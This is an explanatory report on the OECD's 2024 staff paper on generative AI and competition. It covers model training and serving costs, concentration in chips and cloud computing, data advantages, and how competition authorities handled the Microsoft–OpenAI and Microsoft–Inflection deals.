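# The OECD's 2024 paper "Artificial intelligence, data and competition"

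## What the paper is and how it describes the making of generative AI

The OECD's *Artificial intelligence, data and competition* (2024) is a paper about the markets that supply generative AI, which is software that produces text, images, sound or computer code in response to requests in everyday language. The best-known example is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. The paper covers how firms make such products, where a few companies could gain lasting control, and what competition authorities can do about it. These are public bodies that enforce competition law (called antitrust law in the US), such as the UK's Competition and Markets Authority and the US Federal Trade Commission.

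The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental body of 38 mostly rich countries, based in Paris. It gathers statistics, compares national policies and drafts standards, but it cannot regulate or fine companies. Officials from competition authorities meet in its Competition Committee to discuss shared problems. The OECD's permanent staff, called the Secretariat, writes background notes for these discussions.

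Richard May of the OECD's Competition Division wrote "Artificial intelligence, data and competition" with support from Songrim Koo and Alberto Noce. The Secretariat issued it on 6 May 2024, and the OECD published it on 24 May as No. 18 of the OECD Artificial Intelligence Papers. The first page carries a notice that the opinions in the paper do not necessarily reflect the official views of the OECD or its member governments. The paper is therefore staff work, and citing it as OECD policy is a mistake.

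The committee discussed the note on 13 June 2024, at a hearing chaired by the economist Frédéric Jenny. According to the OECD's *Summary of the Hearing on Artificial intelligence, data and competition* (2025), the law professors Thibault Schrepel of the Free University in Amsterdam and Yong Lim of Seoul National University spoke as guests. Nine delegations and BIAC, which represents business at the OECD, also spoke. The Secretariat's key points appeared a year later in the OECD's *Executive Summary of the Hearing on Artificial intelligence, data and competition* (2025), with the caveat that they do not necessarily represent the committee's consensus.

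May acknowledges the paper's limits. It draws on authorities' reports, academic articles, published statistics and the press, so its figures for companies' costs usually come from newspapers or outside estimates. The OECD did not collect information from market participants, whereas an authority conducting a market study asks firms for their contracts, prices and internal documents. May also calls the risks to competition "speculative" and reports no evidence that they were impeding competition at the time.

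### Why a young market deserves attention

Much of an authority's work is compulsory, since it has to review the mergers that firms notify and may have to answer complaints. If the risks are speculative, it might reasonably spend its remaining staff time on something else. Predictions about AI have also failed before. The OECD recalls that in 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average human within three to eight years.

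May sets two conditions for giving the sector special attention: competition problems with a substantial effect might emerge if authorities left the market alone, and intervention could remedy them. May explains in a footnote that the problems need not be likely, as long as they would do real damage if they occurred. May is concerned with lasting market power, meaning a firm's ability to raise prices or lower quality without losing so many customers that the change is unprofitable. A firm with a brilliant new product will have some market power for a while, which is a normal reward for innovation. May worries about a market where firms compete fiercely at first to win it, then compete very little after that.

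May admits that this is circular, because an authority has to study the market to learn whether the two conditions hold, and those conditions are what would justify the study. May suggests starting with a step that takes few resources, such as having a few staff follow developments.

The two conditions would also apply to large parts of any economy, so May looks for reasons particular to generative AI. One is that if firms in many industries come to rely on AI, high prices or poor quality in its supply will affect all of them. The OECD cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that generative AI could add 7% to world GDP over ten years, and experiments in which customer support agents resolved 14% more issues per hour and programmers finished tasks about 55% faster. At the hearing, Jenny mentioned a more pessimistic forecast by the economist Daron Acemoglu. The argument holds even under fairly pessimistic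 forecasts, because it depends only on a fair chance that the technology becomes important.

Another reason is that some digital markets have "tipped", meaning they moved, often irreversibly, to one or a few firms. An authority that starts learning the technology only when tipping is under way will probably be late. The OECD said it held the discussion in 2024 partly because authorities might need time to understand the issues.

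According to the OECD summary of the hearing, the delegates disagreed on this point. The US delegation held that repairing competition afterwards is burdensome, costly and imperfect, so a modest step at the right moment can avoid a drastic one later. The UK rejected a "wait and see approach". BIAC answered that authorities have never lacked the tools for a necessary intervention. Greece doubted whether Article 102 of the EU treaty, which forbids the abuse of a dominant position, can work in time. BIAC's reply does not fully answer that doubt, because even an adequate law can produce a ruling after the rivals have gone.

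The last argument May presents goes beyond ordinary competition analysis. Authorities usually judge a market by the price, quality and choice it gives customers. But a society might object to very few firms controlling a vital technology even if customers benefited, because large firms can turn economic power into political power. They can lobby for weaker rules, or for rules so expensive to follow that small rivals give up. May says this argument could be made but does not endorse it.

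All of these arguments concern the balance between two mistakes. An authority enforces too much when it stops conduct that would have done no harm (a type 1 error), and too little when it allows harmful conduct (a type 2 error). The OECD describes this trade-off in words, but it can also be written as a formula. Suppose an authority thinks a practice will do lasting harm with probability *p*. Let *H* be the loss to society from wrongly failing to act, and *C* the loss from wrongly acting. Acting is better when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, that is, when *p* exceeds *C*/(*C* + *H*). If the two losses are equal, the authority should be more than 50% sure before it acts. If the loss from failing to act is nine times as large, it need only be more than 10% sure. Tipping, wide reach and political power all raise *H*, and so lower the certainty an authority needs.

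*C* may also be large. May lists the burdens intervention places on firms: the time spent answering an authority's questions, the investment delayed while they wait for its decision, and the permanent expense of complying with its orders. These burdens hit small firms hardest, so a badly judged measure can itself become a barrier to entry. Lim warned at the hearing that policy on AI and competition was already drifting from evidence towards precaution. Under the formula above, the arguments for attention justify monitoring quite easily, since it imposes little burden even when nothing turns out to be wrong. They give much weaker support to heavy regulation, because *C* is high and nobody in 2024 had a good estimate of *p*.

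### From raw data to a working service

Economists call the linked activities behind a product its value chain. For AI this chain is more of a web, with the same firm often appearing at several points, but the OECD simplifies it to three stages: building a foundation model, fine-tuning it, and deploying it. One of the paper's examples, a hospital that is the only holder of its admissions data, helps illustrate these stages. The paper gives the example in a single sentence, so this report adds the details below.

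A **foundation model** is a large general-purpose AI model on which developers can build many products. To make one, a developer collects a huge amount of text, and often images or sound, most of it apparently from the public internet. Staff remove unwanted material and cut the rest into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A program then works through the tokens and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, until the model is good at predicting what comes next. This takes a lot of compute, or processing power, most of it from graphics processing units (GPUs), which are chips first designed to draw images on screens that can do many calculations at once. The OECD quotes estimates that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, needed over a thousand high-end GPUs, and that LLaMA, from Facebook's owner Meta, needed over two thousand. A training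 run lasted between 20 and 90 days. The developer also needs specialists and investors.

The result is a model with general abilities. The hospital's model can now summarise a letter and discuss pneumonia, but it contains no information about how this hospital decides who gets a bed. No hospital would build such a model itself.

**Fine-tuning** is further training of an existing model to improve it or fit it to a particular task. The hospital can license a model, or take one whose developer lets others use it freely, and train it on records of what the doctor on duty wrote at past admissions, which ward took the patient and how long the patient stayed. Fine-tuning needs far less data and compute than the first stage, but the data must be accurate and specific. In this case only the hospital has that data, so a software company without access to it will struggle to offer the hospital an equally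 good tool, however much text the company has gathered from the internet.

Fine-tuning can be very cheap. The OECD cites Koala, a model that its makers reportedly trained in 6 hours for less than $100. But they started from LLaMA, which Meta had already paid to develop. Others can enter the market at that cost only while another company offers a good model on acceptable terms. The $100 also excludes the human checking that a hospital would want before using the software with patients.

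**Deployment** means making the model available to users. The hospital could run the model on its own servers, or it could use an application programming interface (API) to send each question over the internet to a supplier's computers and receive only the answer. Individuals mostly use AI through a website or app, or as a feature in software they already have. Suppliers charge by subscription or by usage, and many offer a limited free version.

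Deploying a model also produces data. When a nurse corrects the model's suggestion, for example, the correction could be used for another round of fine-tuning. The OECD calls this a feedback effect, in which more users yield more data, which improves the product and attracts more users. May judged the effect relatively unimportant in 2024 and its future highly uncertain.

### What building a model cost in 2024, and since

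The OECD cites a press figure of over $100 million for the cost of training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. It also cites Stanford University's AI Index, which puts the cost of compute alone at $78 million for GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Because the two GPT-4 figures come from different sources, the difference between them does not measure spending on salaries or data.

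These sums depend heavily on how one counts the cost of the chips. The AI Index priced a training run as though the developer had rented the chips from a cloud provider, a company that sells computing over the internet. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), which builds on that work, spreads the purchase price of the chips over their useful life and charges the run only for its share. By this method GPT-4 cost $40 million and Gemini Ultra $30 million, whereas the AI Index had Gemini Ultra as the more expensive of the two. A newcomer with no chips of its own would pay something closer to the rental price. Epoch AI, the research group behind the study, also estimated that hardware makes up 47–67% of the total cost of developing a leading model, research staff 29–49%, and energy the small remainder.

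Newer cost figures are larger and less certain. As of July 2026, Epoch AI listed Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, as the largest known training run. Epoch AI estimated its cost at $490 million, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Training the Grok 4 AI cost $490 million*. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the cost of the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database over time, counting only the share of the hardware's useful life that each run used, and finds roughly a tenfold rise since GPT-4.

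The true rise in training costs may well be steeper. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts their growth at 3.5 times a year. At that rate, $40 million in March 2023 becomes about $1.7 billion three years later, roughly four times what the tenfold rise implies. The database covers only some models, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of the training data or the length of training for several of their largest models. May left open whether demand for compute would keep growing, and cited Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said in 2023 that the race towards giant models was over. By Epoch AI's count, though, training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

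The cost of a single training run is a poor measure of what it takes to compete. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final runs for models it released. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models that were never released. Final runs accounted for about 23% of this spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers. The OECD's figures of $78 million and $191 million are estimates for such training runs, so they understate the cost for a firm that wants to lead. A firm content to follow may spend less than these estimates because it can skip experiments that others have already paid for, but Denain and Wu looked for signs of that saving and found the evidence from three companies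 inconclusive.

The number of models is harder to compare across years because the counts use different criteria. The OECD reports that developers released 149 foundation models in 2023 and that 98 were open, meaning only that others could use them. Stanford HAI now counts "notable" models, which Epoch AI picks by hand for their technical advances, historical significance or citations. That count was 119 in 2023, 98 in 2024 and 95 in 2025, so comparing the OECD's 149 with the 95 would exaggerate the decline. Developers released 45 of the 95 through an API, the most common form of release in 2025, which lets them keep the model and sell its answers. Only 4 came with open-source training code, though that is a stricter test of openness than the OECD's. The terms of release matter more than the total to the hospital and to anyone hoping to match Koala's $100 cost.

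### Why each answer has a cost

Once a search engine or social network is built, serving one more user costs almost nothing. A generative model has to do new computation for every answer, which May highlights as a difference from other digital markets.

The effect on competition can be seen in the average cost of an answer, *F*/*n* + *c*, where *F* is the cost of building the model, *n* is the number of answers it gives, and *c* is the cost of the compute for one answer. If *c* is close to zero, as with a search engine, the average keeps falling in proportion as the firm grows, and a rival a tenth of the size has ten times the cost per user. If *c* is larger, as with AI, size still helps, but much less beyond a certain point. With invented figures of $100 million for *F* and one cent for *c*, the average is 11 cents at a billion answers, 1.1 cents at 100 billion, and 1.01 cents at a trillion.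 A rival giving 100 billion answers therefore pays less than a tenth of a cent more per answer than a firm giving a trillion.

However, the same cost makes small developers dependent on computing power. Even after training, a small developer needs servers or a cloud provider to serve each customer, and it cannot give its product away for long without a lot of money. This is one reason suppliers often charge by use, so the hospital would pay more in a busy winter than in a quiet summer.

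The OECD quotes an estimate that 40% of one provider's AI chips were answering queries rather than training models. Voronoi, a site for data graphics, puts Anthropic's spending at $2.7 billion on answering users and $4.1 billion on research compute, so answering users also makes up about 40% of that total. Epoch AI's breakdown of Anthropic's spending relies on press reports of the company's own projections for 2025, so the match is only rough support for the OECD's figure.

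When the paper came out in May 2024, it was not clear whether the cost per answer would fall. Epoch AI found that, for work of a given quality, the price per token dropped more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Total spending has risen, however. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and the facilities behind it between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That sum covers research as well as serving users, but serving users is a significant part of running a model. Stanford HAI notes that within months of a model coming into wide use, the energy used to answer queries can exceed the energy used to train it.

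## How a few firms could come to control AI markets

The expense of building and running AI models does not by itself give a few firms control of a market, because investors will fund a newcomer they expect to win customers. Lasting control requires something that newcomers need but cannot buy or copy. The OECD's 2024 paper "Artificial intelligence, data and competition" looks for such barriers at each stage of making an AI service. Some would involve unlawful conduct, while others would limit competition even if every firm obeyed the law, because of the cost structure and customer behaviour in these markets.

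### Scale, scope and feedback from users

AI developers can lower their average costs by spreading the cost of training a model over more sales, but the compute needed for each answer limits these economies of scale. They would be greatest if developers mainly licensed their models to other firms, because those firms would pay to run the models and each further licence would cost the developer almost nothing.

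Chan, Fukushima and Sengupta (2026) point out in *Antitrust Similarities and Differences Between Browser Competition and AI Competition* that the cost per answer also favours providers that own their computing equipment or can cover losses on AI with profits from another business. This makes it more useful for an AI provider to be part of a large technology company.

Such a company may also have economies of scope, which are savings from running several businesses together. A firm with a search engine can train models on its search data and move its engineers to AI projects. May expects this advantage to matter less if customers can easily switch between AI products.

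The feedback effect could do more harm, because it can tip a market towards one firm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the data from every 100 users improves a product enough to attract 50 more. Those 50 attract 25, who attract about 12, and growth dies out at 200 users in total. But if every 100 users attract at least 100 more, growth continues and a firm that starts ahead pulls further ahead. The outcome depends on how good a product rivals can make without the data. May expects the effect to be strongest in specialised work, such as the hospital's admissions, where corrections from staff are hard to find elsewhere.

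Thibault Schrepel told the OECD hearing that the effect works more slowly in AI than in social media. TikTok's algorithm changes daily in response to its users. ChatGPT becomes more valuable as more applications connect to it and more data goes into its training, but its users do not change the model daily. A rival therefore has more time to respond, though the leader's advantage can still grow.

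AI may also produce a feedback effect that doesn't depend on customers. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief from 2026, lists models' ability to improve themselves as one reason an early lead could last. A developer whose best model speeds up the developer's research might stay ahead even if users were free to leave. It could also decide who else may use that model. The brief gives the example of Anthropic, which released its Mythos models only to selected companies for cybersecurity reasons, and warns that this can give those companies an undue advantage.

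### Data that rivals cannot match

Much of the data used to train foundation models is public, so owning a lot of data does not necessarily keep rivals out. May suggests that a better test is whether rivals can replicate the marginal benefit of training on the data, which is the improvement the data makes to a model already trained on everything else.

Google, for example, owns YouTube and could restrict access to the transcripts of its videos. If a rival can get the same improvement from podcasts and broadcasts, the transcripts give Google little lasting power, however many there are. The hospital has far fewer admissions records, but rivals could not replicate their benefit if it gave one AI developer exclusive use of them. The US delegation similarly warned at the OECD hearing that companies with their own health data could easily dominate markets such as AI for genetics.

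An AI supplier's terms of use may allow the supplier to train on a customer's data, so the customer might hand over this advantage without meaning to. The customer's ability to take the data to another supplier therefore matters too.

Synthetic data, which a computer generates to imitate real data, could reduce the advantage of firms that already own large collections of data. Turkey's delegation described it as cheap and limitless, but warned of "model collapse", in which models trained on the output of other models get progressively worse. Copyright law could increase these firms' advantage if courts require developers to license what they now take from the internet.

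### Chips and cloud computing

The 2024 paper cites an estimate that a single supplier, Nvidia, makes up to 80% of GPUs. *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Jackson and Hogg, 2025), a later background note for the OECD's Competition Committee, puts Nvidia's share of GPUs for AI at over 80% and its gross margin at over 70%. The OECD's 2026 brief gives a figure of 90% for 2023. All these estimates of Nvidia's share are very high, but they cover different periods and possibly different products, so they do not show whether it is rising.

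Nvidia's software helps protect its position in AI chips. CUDA, the system developers use to run AI on Nvidia's chips, has become the industry standard, and many tools work only with it. A customer that switches to another company's chips may have to replace much of its own software.

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have designed their own AI chips, and AMD, Nvidia's closest rival, has agreed to supply OpenAI. This puts some pressure on Nvidia, but Jackson and Hogg note that the technology companies have typically offered their chips only through their own cloud services. A developer who uses them to avoid Nvidia comes to depend on a company that may be selling competing models. Most of the new chips also depend on the same manufacturer, the Taiwanese company TSMC, which said in 2024 that 99% of the world's AI accelerators, the chips that do most AI computing, used its technology. TSMC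 in turn relies on the Dutch company ASML, the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced circuits.

Developers who cannot afford their own chips rent them from cloud providers, the largest of which are Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Jackson and Hogg put the three companies' combined share of the world market at over 60%, and the OECD's brief puts it at 74% in 2023. France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, studied this market in 2022 and 2023 and found two practices that could discourage customers from leaving a provider. One is egress fees, which providers charge for moving data out of their cloud. The other is cloud credits, or free computing for new customers, who may have built their systems around the provider by the time the credits run out.

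Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, began its own study of the cloud market in October 2022. It found good results for many customers but similar obstacles to switching, and a year later it referred the market to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). The CMA concluded in its *Summary of final decision* (2025) that competition was not working well. Microsoft and Amazon together received up to 70% of UK customers' spending, according to City AM's *Big tech hits back as CMA flags 'harmful' cloud dominance*. The CMA's investigators recommended considering both firms for "strategic market status", which would let the CMA impose special rules on them.

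The CMA has not yet imposed such rules on their cloud services. In March 2026 it accepted non-binding commitments from both firms on egress fees and on making their services work with rivals' services, as Tech Policy Press reported in *UK Cloud Regulator Opts for Voluntary Commitments, Launches Microsoft Investigation*. According to the CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026), the regulator thought in October that the firms could do more, and it has proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in business software. In November 2026, four years after Ofcom began, the CMA was still collecting evidence from cloud developers.

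New providers have since entered the market. Oracle signed a $300 billion deal to supply OpenAI, and smaller companies such as CoreWeave rent out computing power only for AI. CoreWeave's independence is doubtful, though, because Nvidia has invested in it and agreed to buy its unsold capacity until 2032.

### Specialists, bundles and defaults

A developer also needs people who know how to train models. May expects the supply of specialists to grow, but a shortage could have lasting effects if it kept newcomers out while the leaders were establishing themselves. Firms could make the shortage worse with non-compete clauses, which stop employees from joining a rival, or no-poach agreements, in which employers promise not to hire each other's staff. California courts have a history of refusing to enforce non-compete clauses, and some commentators credit this for part of Silicon Valley's success.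 A rich firm might also pay very high salaries partly to keep specialists away from competitors.

Schrepel argued at the OECD hearing that small teams could still lead, citing Mistral, Midjourney and xAI, which each had fewer than 50 employees. These examples are good evidence that a developer does not need thousands of specialists, but weaker evidence that entry is cheap, since xAI's later Grok 4 was among the most expensive models to train.

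Even an excellent model is of little use to its developer if it cannot reach customers. An established software company can bundle AI with products that people already have, or make its own assistant the default. The hospital's office software, for instance, might include an assistant. To use a rival's, the hospital would have to pay extra, complete another security review and connect the two systems. These inconveniences might be enough to keep it from choosing the rival, even if the software company did nothing to block it.

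Bundling can also benefit customers, who may prefer products that work together from the start. The paper therefore emphasizes interoperability, the ability of different firms' products to work with each other, which would let customers choose a separate assistant without losing that convenience.

Many customers use several suppliers. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026), which represents technology firms, reports that 78% of companies use at least two families of models and 59% use at least three. Chan and colleagues see this as one reason a single firm is less likely to take the whole market than it was with browsers. However, a company with its own programmers can connect three models more easily than a small clinic can. The OECD's 2026 brief also warns that using several suppliers may become harder. As AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision,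 gain access to more of a company's systems, security concerns could make switching more expensive and favour firms that sell AI and cybersecurity together.

### When a supplier is also a rival

According to May, many of these risks arise because several firms operate at more than one level of the value chain, which is called vertical integration. Google, for example, designs chips, runs a cloud service, trains the Gemini models and puts them into its search engine and its Android phones.

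Integration can make products cheaper. When a cloud provider and a separate model developer each add a profit margin, the customer pays both. A company that does both jobs can often earn more by adding a single, smaller margin and selling more. Integration can also bring competition to markets that few firms can afford to enter. Jackson and Hogg observe that large firms from other levels of the chain may be the only likely challengers to Nvidia.

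The danger is foreclosure, which means shutting rivals out by denying them something they need or supplying it on worse terms. The integrated firm profits from this if it gains more as a competitor than it loses as a supplier. The following example uses invented figures and does not come from the OECD's paper.

Suppose a cloud firm sells $100 million of compute a year, at a 30% margin, to a developer whose model competes with its own. Refusing to supply the developer would cost the cloud firm $30 million in profit. The developer has $400 million in sales. If it cannot find compute elsewhere and 40% of those sales move to the cloud firm's model, the cloud firm gains $160 million in sales. At a 50% margin that is $80 million in profit, so refusal pays. If only 10% of the sales move, the cloud firm gains $20 million in profit, and refusal loses money. Refusal breaks even when 15% of the sales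 move.

The alternatives open to the developer and its customers are therefore crucial. If the developer can quickly rent from another provider, few of its customers will leave. If there are many good models, those who do leave may choose someone else's.

A shortage of compute makes refusal less costly for the cloud firm, because other customers are waiting for the capacity the developer would have used. If the firm can resell 80% of it at the same margin, refusal costs only $6 million and is profitable once more than 3% of the developer's sales move to the cloud firm. The developer will also find it harder to get compute elsewhere, so more of its customers are likely to leave. Shortages have been common. Jackson and Hogg cite the CMA's finding that the supply of AI chips had failed to keep up with demand for three years.

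The example covers a single year, but a firm might accept a loss now to weaken a rival permanently. It could also give the rival slower deliveries or older chips, which would be harder for an authority to detect than an outright refusal. But a cloud provider that treats one developer badly may drive away other developers. According to Jackson and Hogg, authorities had taken little enforcement action on AI infrastructure by late 2025, though some investigations were under way.

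### Is the market tipping?

The OECD acknowledges that some experts considered the risks low. The researcher Christophe Carugati and the consultancy Copenhagen Economics, whose 2024 report CCIA commissioned, pointed to the many active firms and the pace of innovation. Schrepel emphasised open models, which others can download and run themselves. He told the OECD hearing that the licences for these models give their developers little scope to change the terms later or withdraw access. A business that builds on such a model is therefore less exposed to a supplier that attracts customers with good terms and then raises prices. But Schrepel also expected strong increasing returns, meaning that success would make further success easier, and wanted authorities to look for practices that keep rivals from reaching the necessary size.

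Yong Lim warned against generalising about AI because the risks differ between models, uses and levels of the value chain, but he added that this did not justify being passive. The UK's experience with cloud services has since supported the US delegation's warning about late remedies. UK authorities identified the obstacles to switching cloud providers in 2023 and were still negotiating about them three years later.

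Evidence from the market for models mostly supports the optimists. The OECD's 2026 brief counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. Over the same period, its quality-adjusted price index fell by nearly 80%. The brief also reports that the number of developers offering the best model available at one price or another rose from two to eight in three years, and that models usually kept such a position for only a few months.

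CCIA's *Generative AI* (2026), written by the consultancy RBB Economics, reaches a similar view of the evidence and favors vigilance over broad regulation in advance. It reports that the lead on a popular coding leaderboard changed 13 times in 22 months. It also reports that, on one service that gives developers access to many models, the combined share of the three largest US model developers fell from about 72% to 29% in the year to June 2026.

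These figures would be surprising in a market that had already tipped, but they are limited evidence of competition. The top model on a leaderboard could keep changing even if only a few rich firms were competing. Developers who use a service offering many models probably switch more readily than most customers. The OECD's brief also notes that agents use far more tokens per task, so a customer may spend more even as the price per token falls.

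Open models have also remained a way for new firms to enter the market, and they limit what the owners of closed models can charge. In December 2026 the best open models, which were Chinese, were some months behind the best closed ones. That gap would hardly matter to a hospital that wants to summarise letters, though it could be decisive for a company selling the most capable coding agent. The hospital would still need chips or a cloud provider to run an open model, so using one would protect it only from dependence on a model developer.

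Concentration is much greater at those other levels, and spending is growing. According to the OECD, the five largest US technology firms spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, with $660 billion forecast for 2026. In a November 2026 securities filing, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. A developer can therefore grow very large without first owning a cloud business, but a newcomer might have to secure computing on a similar scale to challenge the leaders, and much of the developers' revenue will go to their suppliers.

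The OECD's staff have become more worried since 2024. "Artificial intelligence, data and competition", published in May of that year, called the risks "speculative". The 2026 brief calls them "real, persistent and expected to intensify", although it also describes strong competition between model developers. These findings are compatible because competition between developers lowers the price of AI but does little to weaken a dominant chip supplier, since every new developer is another customer for its chips.

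## Partnerships between large technology firms and AI developers, and what authorities can do

Few AI developers can pay for their computing out of revenue. Many have turned to large technology firms, which offer money, cloud services and access to customers in return for a share of the profits or rights over the developer's models. By 2024 the CMA had counted over 90 partnerships linking Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Apple or Nvidia with other AI firms, according to BIAC's submission to the OECD.

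A takeover can reduce competition because one owner then decides what both firms do. The OECD's 2024 paper warns that a partnership may have a similar effect even though the two firms remain legally separate.

Investment alone can weaken rivalry. Suppose, using invented figures, that a technology firm receives 49% of a developer's profits and that both sell a chatbot. If the technology firm wins one of the developer's customers, worth $10 in profit, it loses the $4.90 it would have received as an investor. Its net gain is only $5.10, so it has about half as much reason to compete for the customer.

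A developer with an exclusive cloud supplier cannot turn to another provider when capacity is short, and it may hesitate to launch a product the supplier would dislike. An exclusive licence lets the technology firm use the developer's models in its own products and keep competitors from using them in theirs. A firm that hires most of a rival's staff can gain the rival's skills and leave it too weak to compete.

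But a developer may be unable to compete without these arrangements. BIAC argues that start-ups need partners for computing, money and distribution, and that authorities should judge each agreement individually. The EU delegation told the OECD hearing that a deal between a large firm and a small one may affect competition differently from a deal between two major firms. An authority therefore has to ask what the developer would have done without its partner. The partnership may have removed an independent rival if the developer would have found other investors, but not if it would have run out of money.

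### Microsoft and OpenAI

The OECD paper's main example is Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. It reports that Microsoft invested about $13 billion between 2019 and 2023 and owned 49% of OpenAI in January 2024. Microsoft had less formal power than that percentage suggests. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), Microsoft's share of the profits was capped at a multiple of its investment, and anything above the cap went to the non-profit that controlled OpenAI. Microsoft had only the voting rights that usually protect investors, and it could not appoint a director.

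Microsoft's influence over OpenAI came mostly from contracts. Until January 2025 Microsoft was OpenAI's only supplier of computing power. It also had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology, with exceptions for OpenAI's own use and for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities or greater.

Authorities responded differently to Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, largely because their laws apply under different conditions. In November 2023 Germany's Bundeskartellamt said that the partnership gave Microsoft "material competitive influence". It said it could not review the investments of 2019 and 2021, however, because OpenAI had no substantial operations in Germany then. OpenAI did have such operations by 2023, so further deals might need approval. The European Commission said in January 2024 that it would check whether EU merger rules applied. Those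 rules require a lasting change of control, and Margrethe Vestager, then the competition commissioner, announced in June 2024 that the Commission had found no such change. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chose to study the partnership and two others.

The UK investigation went furthest. British law recognises three levels of control: material influence over a company's policy, the ability to determine that policy ("de facto control"), and a controlling interest. The CMA can review a deal that gives a firm any of these, or that moves it up a level. According to Macfarlanes' *Competition law at a technological inflection point*, the CMA once found that Amazon could have material influence over the delivery company Deliveroo with a stake of only 16%. The target must also have enough UK turnover, or the two firms together must supply at least a quarter of some product or service. After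 a merger, the CMA has four months to act from when the important facts become public.

The CMA believed that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019, and Microsoft agreed. But the CMA had not investigated in 2019, when OpenAI sold nothing in the UK, and that deadline had passed by the time OpenAI mattered. When Microsoft told the CMA about its $10 billion investment in early 2023, the CMA again declined to investigate, on the grounds that Microsoft's influence had not changed. After that, it could intervene only if Microsoft had moved from material influence to de facto control.

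Events in November 2023 gave some reason to think Microsoft had gained influence over OpenAI. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Two days later Microsoft announced that it had hired him, and it then offered jobs to any OpenAI employees who wanted to follow. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and within five days of the dismissal Altman was back and most of the board was leaving. The CMA began looking into the partnership the next month.

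The CMA concluded that Microsoft had influenced these events but had not driven them. Microsoft learned of the dismissal less than an hour before the public did, and the staff's threat to resign also put great pressure on the board. The evidence of Microsoft's influence over OpenAI's ordinary business was mixed. In early 2023 OpenAI discussed with Microsoft a plan to work with a company whose software competed with Microsoft's, and the collaboration did not go ahead. OpenAI at first told the CMA that Microsoft had no material influence over it, but later gave examples of how Microsoft used its leverage. But OpenAI also made a deal with Apple, raised money from new investors and joined Stargate, a project to build data centres with Oracle, SoftBank and others.

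In March 2025 the CMA decided that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI but did not control it, so the CMA had no power to review the partnership. It said this decision did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns. It had worried that Microsoft might restrict rivals' access to OpenAI's models in cloud computing and office software, where Microsoft was already strong, but it did not have to decide whether that was likely.

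The decision also does not settle how much control Microsoft had in 2023. The CMA assessed whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI at the time of the decision, and it gave particular weight to changes that had made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft's computing. Microsoft had announced those changes only six weeks before the decision. According to the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* page, the authority invited comments in December 2023, formally launched its inquiry on 4 March 2025 and announced the result the next day.

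The two companies have since loosened their ties further. Microsoft (2026) set out the latest terms in April.

| | 2023 agreement | After January 2025 | After April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cloud supply** | Microsoft only | Microsoft has first refusal on new capacity and remains the only supplier for OpenAI's API | OpenAI can serve customers from any cloud; Microsoft remains its main cloud partner |
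| **Microsoft's licence** | Exclusive, with exceptions | Exclusive, with exceptions | Non-exclusive, until 2032 |
| **Revenue sharing** | Each pays the other | Each pays the other | Only OpenAI pays, until 2030 and up to a cap |

The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology* puts Microsoft's stake in OpenAI at 27%. This is a share of equity after OpenAI became a for-profit business in late 2025. The earlier figure of 49% was a claim on capped profits, so the drop does not mean that Microsoft sold nearly half its holding. According to the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026), Microsoft also gave up its right of first refusal at that time, and Amazon has since said it plans to invest $50 billion in OpenAI.

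OpenAI therefore escaped exclusivity by negotiating, without an order from any authority. This is some evidence that partnerships can become more open on their own. But OpenAI had one of the world's most popular AI products and many investors waiting to fund it. A smaller developer might have had to accept the original terms for as long as they lasted.

### Hiring a rival's team

In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost everyone at Inflection, the AI company behind the chatbot Pi, including two of its three founders. It also took a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology. Microsoft did not buy the company, so the deal did not look like a merger. Andreas Mundt, the head of the Bundeskartellamt, suggested that such tactics might require new legislation.

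The CMA found that its existing powers were enough to review Microsoft's hiring of Inflection staff. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* explains that British merger law covers "enterprises", which can be just part of a business's activities. The CMA asked whether Microsoft had acquired enough to continue what Inflection had been doing. The team was the core of the business because AI products go out of date quickly without further development. With the licence, the team could carry on its plans inside Microsoft. The CMA thought that acquiring a team with the right know-how might count as a merger even without other assets.

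To review Microsoft's deal with Inflection, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority had to find that the companies had a combined share of at least a quarter of some market. It reached that threshold by using visits to chatbot websites to measure share and by counting ChatGPT as Microsoft's product, because Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI. Inflection added no more than five percentage points.

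The CMA cleared the deal in September 2024. Pi had few users and had struggled to keep them, and competitors could easily copy the emotional intelligence that was meant to set it apart. The potential business customers that had looked at Inflection's models did not find them more attractive than established alternatives.

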